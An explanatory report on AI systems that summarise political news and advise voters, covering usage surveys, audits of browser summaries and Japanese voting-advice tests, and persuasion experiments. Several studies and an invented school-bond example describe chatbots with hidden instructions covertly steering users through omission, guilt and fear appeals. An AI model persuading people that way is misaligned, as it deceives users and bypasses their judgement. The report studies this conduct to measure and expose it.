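# Persuasion and manipulation when AI explains political news or acts for citizens

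## What AI does between citizens and politics, and how its influence is measured

Few people learn about politics firsthand. Newspapers, broadcasters and parties have long stood between citizens and their governments. Search engines and social media joined them in recent decades, followed by AI systems. Most of these AI systems are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which run on large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text to write new text on request. An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between a citizen and political information or institutions, whether it summarises, advises, drafts or acts.

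Search engines and news feeds already stood between citizens and politics, influencing which articles people see. Language models have more power because they also rewrite the articles before people see them. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*. Critics fear that such systems will shift what people believe, make people dependent and make their opinions more alike. The evidence on whether any of this happens comes from several kinds of study, which report results in units that are easy to confuse.

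### Explaining, advising, drafting, acting

AI's most familiar role between citizens and politics is explaining the news. A reader facing a long article about a budget dispute might click her browser's summary button and read five sentences instead of fifty, or ask a chatbot what the dispute is about. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that, across 45 markets, 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask them follow-up questions, more than the 35% who use them to get the latest news.

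Some people go further and ask AI for advice on how to vote. *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a story by the American public radio network NPR, follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote, and then compared the candidates by the criteria he gave. Such a comparison comes close to a recommendation when the user is deciding how to fill in a ballot.

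AI also drafts messages from citizens to politicians. For example, a tenant who wants a safer street crossing types two lines into a chatbot, then signs the polished letter it produces and sends it to her councillor. The councillor may read arguments that the tenant never thought of.

An AI proxy speaks, ranks options or votes in a particular person's name. Suppose a housing cooperative is deciding how to spend its repair fund, and a member who cannot attend the meeting tells an AI proxy what she cares about. The proxy then argues with the other members, or their proxies, and ranks the options for her. So far, AI proxies are used this way only in a few trials.

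A slanted explanation may change what a citizen thinks, while a slanted letter or proxy may mislead officials or fellow citizens about her opinion without changing it.

### How many people use AI this way

The measured share of Americans who get news from chatbots depends heavily on the wording of the question. In August 2026, 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a report for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The figure rises to 35% when those who do so "rarely" are included, and falls to 1% when people are asked for their preferred way of getting news.

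The Reuters Institute found that weekly use rose from 7% to 10% globally, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. According to the trade paper Press Gazette, the same data show no rise in the United States or Britain. This seems to conflict with Pew's American trend, but both can be right, because a person who "sometimes" gets news from a chatbot may not do so every week, and Pew ran its survey two months after the Reuters Institute had published. A third poll, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), found that 11% of Americans get information about the government from a chatbot every day, up from 6% in 2024. Only 3% told Pew that they "often" get news from one, perhaps because people do not think of a question about taxes or benefits as news.

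Fewer people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of U.S. adults do so, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. Among the 427 respondents in this group, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on a local news site. Those who wanted suggestions make up about one in thirty U.S. adults, though the 40% figure has a margin of error of nearly six points either way. This use could grow. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 people, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 37% said they would be comfortable letting a chatbot help them decide on a candidate.

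All these figures count people who choose to use a chatbot. Many more people see AI text without asking for it. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes. That figure covers searches on every subject, and Google turns its summaries off for some news queries, especially breaking news. Still, when Americans want to check a story about the midterms, 37% turn first to an internet search and 4% to a chatbot, according to AP-NORC. Most voters are therefore more likely to see an AI's account of politics on a search page than in a chatbot.

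Trust in chatbots is low but varies between groups. In the same poll, chatbots ranked last of fifteen sources of information about the government, with 7% of adults trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. Much of the distrust comes from people who don't use them. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Use for news is also higher among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), who presumably hold firmer opinions than most and may be harder to persuade.

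### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers have variously described it as influence that bypasses reason, pressure short of coercion, and trickery. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, a version of the trickery view. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, both happen openly. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the manipulator plants a false belief.

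*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. To apply this definition to transcripts, the researchers look for eight cues in a model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making someone doubt their surroundings, making someone doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

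An invented example shows where honest argument ends. A town is about to vote on a bond that would replace a school roof and cost each household $60 a year. A resident asks a chatbot what the measure would do. The chatbot's operator wants the bond to pass and says so in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, which users normally do not see.

Suppose the chatbot tells her that it is arguing for the bond, cites the engineers' report on the leaks and states the cost. This is honest argument, and she can read the report, weigh the $60 and disagree. Now suppose it presents the same facts as a neutral overview but omits that the school district has reserves that would pay for half the roof. Every sentence is still true, but by Susser and colleagues' definition this is manipulation, because someone is deliberately and secretly steering her by exploiting her trust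 in an overview that looks impartial. The omission may well count as misrepresentation under the DeepMind definition, yet it matches none of the eight cues.

In another version, the chatbot says which side it is on and adds that any parent who votes no will have to live with it when the ceiling comes down. On DeepMind's list, this counts as an appeal to guilt and fear. Susser and colleagues would hesitate to call it manipulation, because they hold that manipulation succeeds only when the target does not notice it. They suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation.

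Each account has a weakness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledges that hidden influence is the field's most influential definition of manipulation, but warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), on which the DeepMind study builds, concedes that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, because ordinary conversations mix the two. Both accounts fit a wider definition, in which manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding the attempt to influence them. Under this definition, a transcript alone will not always show whether influence was manipulative. In the school-roof example, someone would have to know about the reserves to notice the omission, and see the system prompt to learn the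 motive.

Researchers also disagree about what is wrong with manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the disrespect in trying to bypass someone's reason, and it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm requires that the person change her mind or behaviour to her detriment. Susser and colleagues see loss of autonomy as the deepest harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that manipulation can succeed without reducing a person's autonomy, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to demonstrate it empirically. That seems right, and the other feared harms need to be demonstrated in the same way.

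### What would count as evidence of harm

Researchers can measure whether an AI shifted people's beliefs by comparing the later opinions of people who used it with those of otherwise similar people who did not. A difference shows influence but not necessarily harm, since a voter who changes her mind after learning a true and relevant fact is no worse off. To show harm, researchers would also need evidence that the new belief is false, that the means were manipulative, or that one operator can push a great many people the same way.

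Reliance means letting an AI find, weigh or express political views for you to the point where your own ability or willingness to do so may weaken. Heavy use alone does not prove it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks, discusses a study in which frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. The study measured participants only once and used self-reported AI use, so the result fits equally well with weaker critical thinkers using AI more often. Better evidence would come from randomly assigning people to work with or without AI for months, then taking it away and testing whether those who had used it were worse at finding out a candidate's position, or gave up sooner.

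Homogenisation is the process by which texts or opinions become more alike because they pass through the same or similar AI systems. Measuring it requires looking at how spread out they are. Suppose five people rate a policy at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100, and after a month with the same chatbot they rate it at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The average is still 50, so a study that reported only averages would miss the change. Opinions can also move apart. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might reinforce whatever way a user already leans. A chatbot that flattered everyone would widen the spread, again with little change in the average.

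### How to read the studies and their numbers

Surveys can show who uses AI but not how it affects them. An audit gives a deployed AI system many controlled inputs and measures the outputs. Xia and colleagues audited the summary features of three web browsers, comparing 41,331 summaries with the 13,777 news articles behind them for accuracy, emotional tone and slant, meaning a systematic lean toward one political side through wording, selection or sources. Such an audit can cover more text than any panel of volunteers could read and can establish that the text is slanted, but because no readers take part, it can't show whether the slant influences anyone.

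That requires an experiment on people, and the DeepMind study is a good example. Its 10,101 participants, in the United States, Britain and India, first rated their view of a topic, such as a public policy, from 0 to 100. The study then randomly assigned them either to talk to an AI model with covert instructions to argue one side or to read a set of information cards. Afterwards everyone rated the topic again. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment, so if their later ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. The size of the measured effect also depends on what the comparison group received. Here the cards were one-sided too, so the experiment measured how much more a conversation changes views than one-sided reading does, which is less than the conversation's effect compared with nothing at all.

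The study also shows why process and outcome need separate measurements. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's minds they changed.

Researchers report such changes in several units, which the school-roof vote can illustrate. If residents who did not talk to the chatbot rate the bond at 50 out of 100 on average, and those who did rate it at 55, the effect is 5 points on a 100-point scale. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely opinions spread around their average. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.20 SD. If everyone above 50 votes yes and opinions follow a bell curve, the yes vote rises from 50% to about 58%, a gain of 8 percentage points.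 Some studies, including DeepMind's, instead report an odds ratio, which here compares odds of 58:42 with odds of 50:50 and is about 1.4.

So far, the example has assumed that every resident in the chatbot group discussed the bond. Experiments often require such conversations, and DeepMind required at least five exchanges. People at home don't have to discuss politics with a chatbot, and the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that persuasive conversations rarely come about naturally. An intent-to-treat effect accounts for this by averaging the effect of being in the group with chatbot access over everyone in that group, including those who never raised the subject. If one resident in ten raises it, all the effects shrink to about a tenth.

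| Invented case | Points out of 100 | SD effect | Change in yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone discusses the bond; bell curve of opinions | 5 | 0.20 | 8 percentage points |
| One in ten discusses it (intent-to-treat) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8 percentage points |
| Everyone discusses it; half the town starts at 10, half at 90 | 5 | 0.125 | none |

In the divided town in the last row, the same 5-point shift changes no votes because nobody is close enough to the middle to cross it. Estimating an effect on an election from an effect on a scale requires assumptions about how many people are undecided and whether the shift lasts until polling day.

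Small effects also require large samples to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 400 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.20 SD, and about 40,000 in each to detect one of 0.02 SD, although measuring opinions beforehand reduces both numbers. A small study that finds no effect of everyday chatbot use may therefore have missed an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

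## News summaries in three web browsers

Xia and colleagues audited browser summaries using 1,000 political articles from each of 15 American outlets, published between January 2024 and June 2025. Five outlets lean left (including MSNBC and the New York Times), five are centrist (including the Associated Press) and five lean right (including Fox News and the Wall Street Journal). In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and requested a summary as an ordinary user would. After discarding failed attempts, very short pieces and videos, the researchers had 13,777 articles, each with three summaries. They had also considered two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise them.

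### How accurate the summaries were

To score accuracy, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, split each summary into sentences that make sense on their own, replacing words like "he" with names, and compare each sentence with the article. A sentence counted as supported only if the article supported every fact in it, as contradicted if any fact conflicted with the article, and as unverifiable if the article neither supported nor contradicted something in it. A summary's accuracy is the percentage of its sentences that are supported.

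Suppose a summary contains the sentence "The school board voted 5–2 on Monday to put the bond on the ballot, which angered some parents." If the article reports the vote but doesn't mention parents, the sentence is labeled unverifiable, even though most of it is right. If the article gives the vote as 4–3, the sentence is labeled contradicted. This strict test seems dependable. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94% of 880 sentences, while two people working separately agreed on 87% of a subsample.

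On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported, 14.7% were unverifiable and 2.5% were contradicted. Accuracy depended heavily on the browser and hardly at all on the outlet's politics.

| Browser | Supported | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 9.9% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 14.3% | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

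Edge did best when measured by sentence, but Comet produced more error-free summaries, presumably because Edge's summaries are longer or its errors are spread across more summaries.

Many of these errors are small. An annotator reviewed the 163 faulty sentences among the 880 and found that about a quarter of the unverifiable ones were harmless, because they added correct background or drew on text elsewhere on the web page. Nine sentences, about 1% of the total, contained claims that were entirely invented. One of them gave "due to security concerns" as Trump's reason for declining to name the cities where immigration raids would begin, a reason that does not appear in the article. The nine sentences came from nine different summaries out of 90, so about one summary in ten contained an invented claim.

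Misattribution was more common, accounting for 51 of the 163 faulty sentences. One article reported that a rights advocate expected about 200 immigration agents to start raids before dawn in Chicago, and that local officials expected raids in several cities. The summary also attributed the advocate's details to the officials. Xia and colleagues regard most of the inaccuracies as relatively minor. That seems too generous for political news, where who said something is often what matters most.

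The accuracy score also ignores omissions. A summary of the school-roof proposal that left out the district's reserves would score 100%.

### What happened to slant and emotion

To measure slant, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, label the articles and the summaries on the same scales. It rated ideology on a five-point scale from very left to very right, with instructions to judge the writer's framing and ignore the views of people quoted. It labeled stance toward each party as negative, neutral or positive, and anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong. The researchers counted a summary as softening its article if its label was closer to neutral than the article's.

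By this measure, summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones, and 94.7% of the neutral articles received neutral summaries. The browsers rarely added slant to neutral articles, but they failed to reduce it in around seven in ten slanted ones.

The summaries reduced anger more than fear. About 60% of the articles expressed some anger, compared with 41% of Comet's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 20% of Edge's. Only 21.2% of fearful articles received less fearful summaries, and 11.7% of articles without fear received summaries that expressed some.

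The added fear came mostly from shortening the articles. One MSNBC article had 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic, on whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks", payments named after the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The summaries opened by stating flatly that the payments were almost certainly not coming. The browsers had left out the article's qualifications, though they had not made anything up.

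### The gap between the parties

The summaries softened favourable news about Republicans more often than critical news about them. Averaged over the browsers, 41.2% of the 835 articles favourable to Republicans received neutral summaries, compared with 22.6% of the 4,203 articles critical of Republicans. For Democrats, the rates were almost the same, at 34.9% of favourable articles and 33.3% of critical ones.

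A simple calculation suggests that this tilts the balance of news a reader sees further against Republicans. The sample starts with 5.0 articles critical of Republicans for every favourable one. Removing 22.6% of the critical articles leaves 3,253, and removing 41.2% of the favourable ones leaves 491, so the ratio rises to 6.6. The calculation leaves out neutral articles whose summaries acquired a stance. There were few of them, but they matter because the favourable group is so small. The label counts that Xia and colleagues published for each browser include them.

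| Text | Critical of Republicans | Favourable to Republicans | Critical per favourable | Surplus of critical texts, per 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 4,203 | 835 | 5.0 | 24.4 |
| Simple calculation | 3,253 | 491 | 6.6 | 20.0 |
| Edge summaries | 3,371 | 470 | 7.2 | 21.1 |
| Chrome summaries | 3,391 | 652 | 5.2 | 19.9 |
| Comet summaries | 3,569 | 717 | 5.0 | 20.7 |

The ratio barely changes in Chrome and Comet, so the simple calculation exaggerates the effect for them. In Edge it changes to 7.2. The last column falls for every browser because the summaries contain fewer attacks on Republicans than the articles do, but in Edge attacks make up a larger share of the partisan pieces. None of these figures describes a real person's reading, since nobody reads 15 outlets in equal amounts.

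Edge's summaries are less balanced ideologically than the articles by either method of counting. Among the articles, left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones by 3.2 per 100. That surplus doubles to 6.5 in Edge's summaries and shrinks to less than 1.5 in Chrome's and Comet's.

Xia and colleagues argue that the party gap may come from how journalists write rather than from bias in the browsers. They read 20 articles and their 60 summaries and concluded that praise often depends on upbeat framing and selective quotation, which summaries easily lose, while criticism is usually the substance of an article and is kept. This alone would produce a similar gap for Democrats, which the audit did not find. But they also noticed that criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in articles that praise Republicans, so summaries drop it more easily than criticism of Republicans, which tends to fill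 the whole article. Together, the two patterns are consistent with the audit's results, although 20 articles is a small sample.

Labelling errors may widen the gap too. GPT-5.2's labels for stance toward Republicans matched a human annotator's in 82 of 100 sampled texts. If it wrongly labels a neutral article as favourable and then labels the summary correctly, the pair counts as softening. Such errors would distort the results for favourable articles more than those for critical ones, because the favourable group is a fifth the size.

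Neither explanation accounts for the differences between browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge neutralised 53% of the articles favourable to Republicans, Chrome 40% and Comet 31%. Comet wrote that one article argues that blaming Trump for something is misleading, while Edge wrote that the same article discusses whether Trump is responsible. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes as a "clear, neutral" one. It used "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may really be biased here, and the evidence supports them.

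The averages also combine subjects on which the shifts went in opposite directions. On immigration, 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones received more neutral summaries. On Israel and the Middle East, 33% of right-leaning articles and 45% of left-leaning ones did.

### Why the broadcasters found more errors

Earlier audits were much less favourable. In February 2025 the BBC found significant issues in more than half of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to the German broadcaster DW, almost a fifth of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the audit with the BBC on a larger scale. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot,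 Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (opinions added by the assistant itself).

They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

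Much of the disagreement with the browser audit comes from the difference in tasks. A browser summarises a page that is already open, whereas an assistant asked "Is Trump starting a trade war?" has to find and combine sources, which may be out of date or partisan. Even without counting sourcing problems, 48% of the answers to that question had significant issues, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. When Radio France's journalists asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as fact. A browser summarising a news report would have had little opportunity to make that mistake.

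The results also depend on the unit of measurement. Xia and colleagues counted sentences, while the EBU counted whole answers, so one bad sentence in ten gives a summary 90% accuracy by Xia and colleagues' measure but could make the whole answer count as flawed by the EBU's. Nearly three quarters of the browser summaries contain at least one sentence that the article does not fully support. This share is not far below the 81% of assistants' answers in which journalists found an issue of any size, though the two audits define a flaw differently.

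The judges differed too. The journalists could notice missing context, which GPT-5.5 did not check for, but they were also assessing products that compete with their employers for readers. The systems were also changing quickly. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The broadcasters gathered their answers in May and June 2025, but the 45% figure was still circulating 13 months later, for example in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). That figure measured answers to questions, not summaries, and is a poor guide to how assistants perform now.

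### What neutral wording can lose

Other researchers have also found that models shift news toward the centre. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 articles from a collection that sorts news into left, centre and right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then judged each summary's leaning. When the models were told simply to be faithful, the judge's label matched the article's only about 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Across the experiment, most errors were texts the judge placed in the centre. Even when GPT-5 was explicitly told to write a right-leaning summary, the judge recognised it as right-leaning only 61% of the time, compared with 89% for left-leaning summaries. The figures for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, were 83% and 95%, so the shift is not inevitable in language models.

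Some of the apparent shift toward the centre may come from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, because it also overused the "centre" label when it rated the original articles. Kennedy and colleagues suspect that cautious safety training makes models shift toward the centre, but they did not test this.

Older models also changed the tone of news, but less consistently in one direction. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or dated models, including GPT-3.5, summarise 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Between 22% and 26% of the summaries had a different tone from the interview. Shifts from negative to neutral were only slightly more common than shifts from neutral to negative.

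Whether softening improves a summary depends on what it removes. Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to treat framing that supports action on climate change as left-leaning, and critical attention to a party's failures as a negative stance. Because these labels don't distinguish spin from justified alarm or criticism, a summary that drops a well-founded warning about floods, or a fair judgement that a minister failed, can count as less biased.

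A news report can also lose its point by being too discreet. In a presidential debate in September 2024, Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) argue in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* that a model that omits this claim or plays it down hides an event that shaped public debate. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* raises a related worry, that models give a sanitised, consensus version of events and so spread majority accounts far more than minority ones. Edge removed a small piece of disagreement when it rewrote an argument about Trump as a discussion, because the reader never learns that the journalist took a side. Summaries may also make accounts of the news more alike, though the audit did not measure this.

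There is a good case for calmer summaries. Partisan news increases hostility between parties, and relentlessly negative news drives people away from politics, as Xia and colleagues point out. A calmer version might keep some of those people informed. Their close reading suggests that summaries usually keep substantive criticism, so the greater risk is probably that they lose urgency and argument. But 78% of highly engaging articles also received less engaging summaries, and a dull account of politics could put people off too.

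### What slanted accounts do to readers

Xia and colleagues call for experiments that test whether the summaries change minds by comparing people who read them with people who read the original articles. A softened summary of a partisan article may influence readers less than the article itself.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on history rather than news. The researchers gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries taken from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted for a liberal framing, a conservative one or none in particular. Everyone then answered questions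 on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 SD |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 SD |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 SD |

The default summaries matter most here because nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade anyone. Their effect is small and statistically fragile, since it is significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The study also shows only that GPT-4o's summaries shifted opinions relative to Wikipedia's account, which may not be neutral. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people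 who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, right after reading, so it could not show whether the effect grows or fades.

Deliberate slant has larger effects, at least in the laboratory. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each chat with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most used the chatbot like a reference book, and 81% of opening questions asked what the subject was. On subjects that liberals usually support, the odds that members of either party would make a more conservative shift in opinion were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot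 as with the neutral one. The liberal chatbot had no more effect on these subjects than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one also moved people to the left.

In another task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot took 6.6 points from public safety and added 5.0 to education.

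These effects are better evidence of what a determined operator could do than of what ordinary browser summaries do, since those mostly reduce slant. The participants also had little prior knowledge of the subjects in the first task, and had to exchange at least three messages with the chatbot in each task. But participants who noticed that their chatbot was biased moved about as far as those who did not, which is relevant to any slanted explanation. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign either characteristic, so these comparisons cannot show whether a warning label or a lesson about AI would protect anyone.

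## Voting advice in Japan's 2026 election and in the US midterms

Some people would rather ask a chatbot which party to vote for than read the news and decide for themselves. Researchers can test the chatbot's answers by posing as voters. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, did this 36,300 times in the week before Japan's general election of 8 February 2026.

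The prime minister called the election at very short notice, and the parties published their manifestos only days before the vote. Many people turned to AI. Komine and Hamada (2026), in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election*, counted 4,700 posts on X in January that mentioned the election and asked Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, a question. Miyazaki and Hall studied the ballot on which Japanese voters choose a party rather than a local candidate. Eleven parties competed, and voters had little tactical reason to pick any but their favourite.

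### How the experiment worked

Each prompt, written in Japanese, asked a model to search the web and choose one of the eleven parties for a man or a woman living in an urban or rural part of one of eleven regions. In 24 of the 25 versions, the voter also named the issue that mattered most and gave an opinion on it. These versions covered twelve issues, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each. For example, one voter wanted to protect Article 9, the constitution's pacifist clause, because changing it could lead to war, while another wanted to write the Self-Defence Forces into the constitution. The remaining version included no issue or opinion.

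The combinations make 1,100 profiles per model per day. Miyazaki and Hall gave them to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and the older GPT-4o Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which searched posts on X as well as the web. They tested four models for seven days and GPT-4o Mini for five.

Using invented voters makes it easier to tell what produced a recommendation. Real people who want to keep Article 9 may also be older, live in different places and phrase their questions differently, and any of these differences could affect the answer. In the experiment, every opinion appears equally often with each gender, region and type of area. If the Article 9 profiles receive a party's name more often than the profiles without an opinion, the opinion must be the cause.

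The disadvantage is that few voters would write such a prompt. Real voters are likely to mention several issues, ask follow-up questions and use an app with its own system prompt, whereas Miyazaki and Hall sent single messages through the companies' programming interfaces.

### Where the recommendations went

Miyazaki and Hall report that opinions moved a party's share of the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and location moved it by 0.5 to 7. This is partly reassuring, since voters presumably want advice based on their views rather than their gender. But left-leaning opinions mostly led to recommendations for the Japanese Communist Party, which holds about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house.

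The range of 50 to 98 points describes the strongest effects, but the full results vary more, as this selection shows. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the Communist Party's share of recommendations, compared with profiles that gave no opinion.

| Left-leaning opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok (web) | Grok (web and X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate political donations | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 | 100 |
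| Protect Article 9 | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| Spend on welfare, not defence | 58 | 66 | 70 | 74 | 87 |
| Let spouses keep separate surnames | 9 | 48 | 44 | 28 | 46 |
| Cooperate with China | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| End the consumption tax on food | 5 | −7 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 1 | −7 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

Averaged over all twelve issues, the effect ranges from 29 points for GPT-4o Mini to 60 for Grok. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay in Hall's newsletter Free Systems, overstates the result by saying that the models "overwhelmingly" sent left-leaning voters to the Communists. That is true for corporate donations but not for foreign workers, where GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). The left-leaning profile on that issue included the argument that companies were going bankrupt for lack of staff, which may have sounded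 more like a business owner's view than a socialist's.

Still, the concentration on the Communists needs explaining, because at least one other party shared each of their left-leaning positions, usually the Social Democratic Party and often Reiwa Shinsengumi. The clearest case of bad advice concerned China. In a newspaper questionnaire, the Social Democrats and the centre-right Innovation party supported closer ties with China, while the Communists neither supported nor opposed them. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini nevertheless recommended the Communists to many voters who wanted cooperation.

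On other issues the models may have only been breaking ties, because each prompt required them to name a single party. If a model rates two parties as equally good matches for a voter but always names the same one first, that party gets every recommendation. Asking for the three best matches might have produced a far less lopsided result, though a voter who read only the first line would still miss the second party.

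The models did not generally lean left. When the voter gave no opinion, Grok and GPT-4o Mini recommended the LDP in 41% to 50% of cases, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini usually declined to choose. The Communist Party's share ranged from zero to 7.3%. When the voter supported amending the constitution, the LDP's share rose by 50 to 68 percentage points, so the models could also steer right-leaning voters towards one party, though a much larger one.

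The pattern also appeared in more capable models. On 17 March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test with 100 profiles for each of four companies' most capable models at the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With web search on, left-leaning opinions raised the Communist share by 39 to 60 points. The test was not quite the same as before, because the election had taken place five weeks earlier and the models could look up the result.

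### Does an open newspaper explain it?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the models' recommendations of the Communist Party to the sources that the models can read. Major Japanese newspapers try to block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, to stop AI companies from using their articles without permission. The Communist Party's website, including its daily newspaper *Akahata* ("Red Flag"), is open to everyone. By their account, a model searching for political news finds a great deal of *Akahata*, treats it as independent journalism and recommends the party that publishes it.

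The party's open website and the models' citations of it are well documented. The site was the second most cited source for GPT-5 Mini and for the version of Grok that searched only the web, and the third most cited for the version that also searched X. Gemini included links in only 0.1% of its answers, so the sources it used are unknown.

The evidence that the AI models could not access newspapers is much weaker. National newspapers were the main source in 48% of the web-only Grok's answers, and the newspaper it cited most was Nikkei, which is suing the AI company Perplexity. The publishers mostly rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit but cannot block a crawler that ignores it. Miyazaki and Hall discuss what would happen if the restrictions were broadly enforced, which suggests that they were not.

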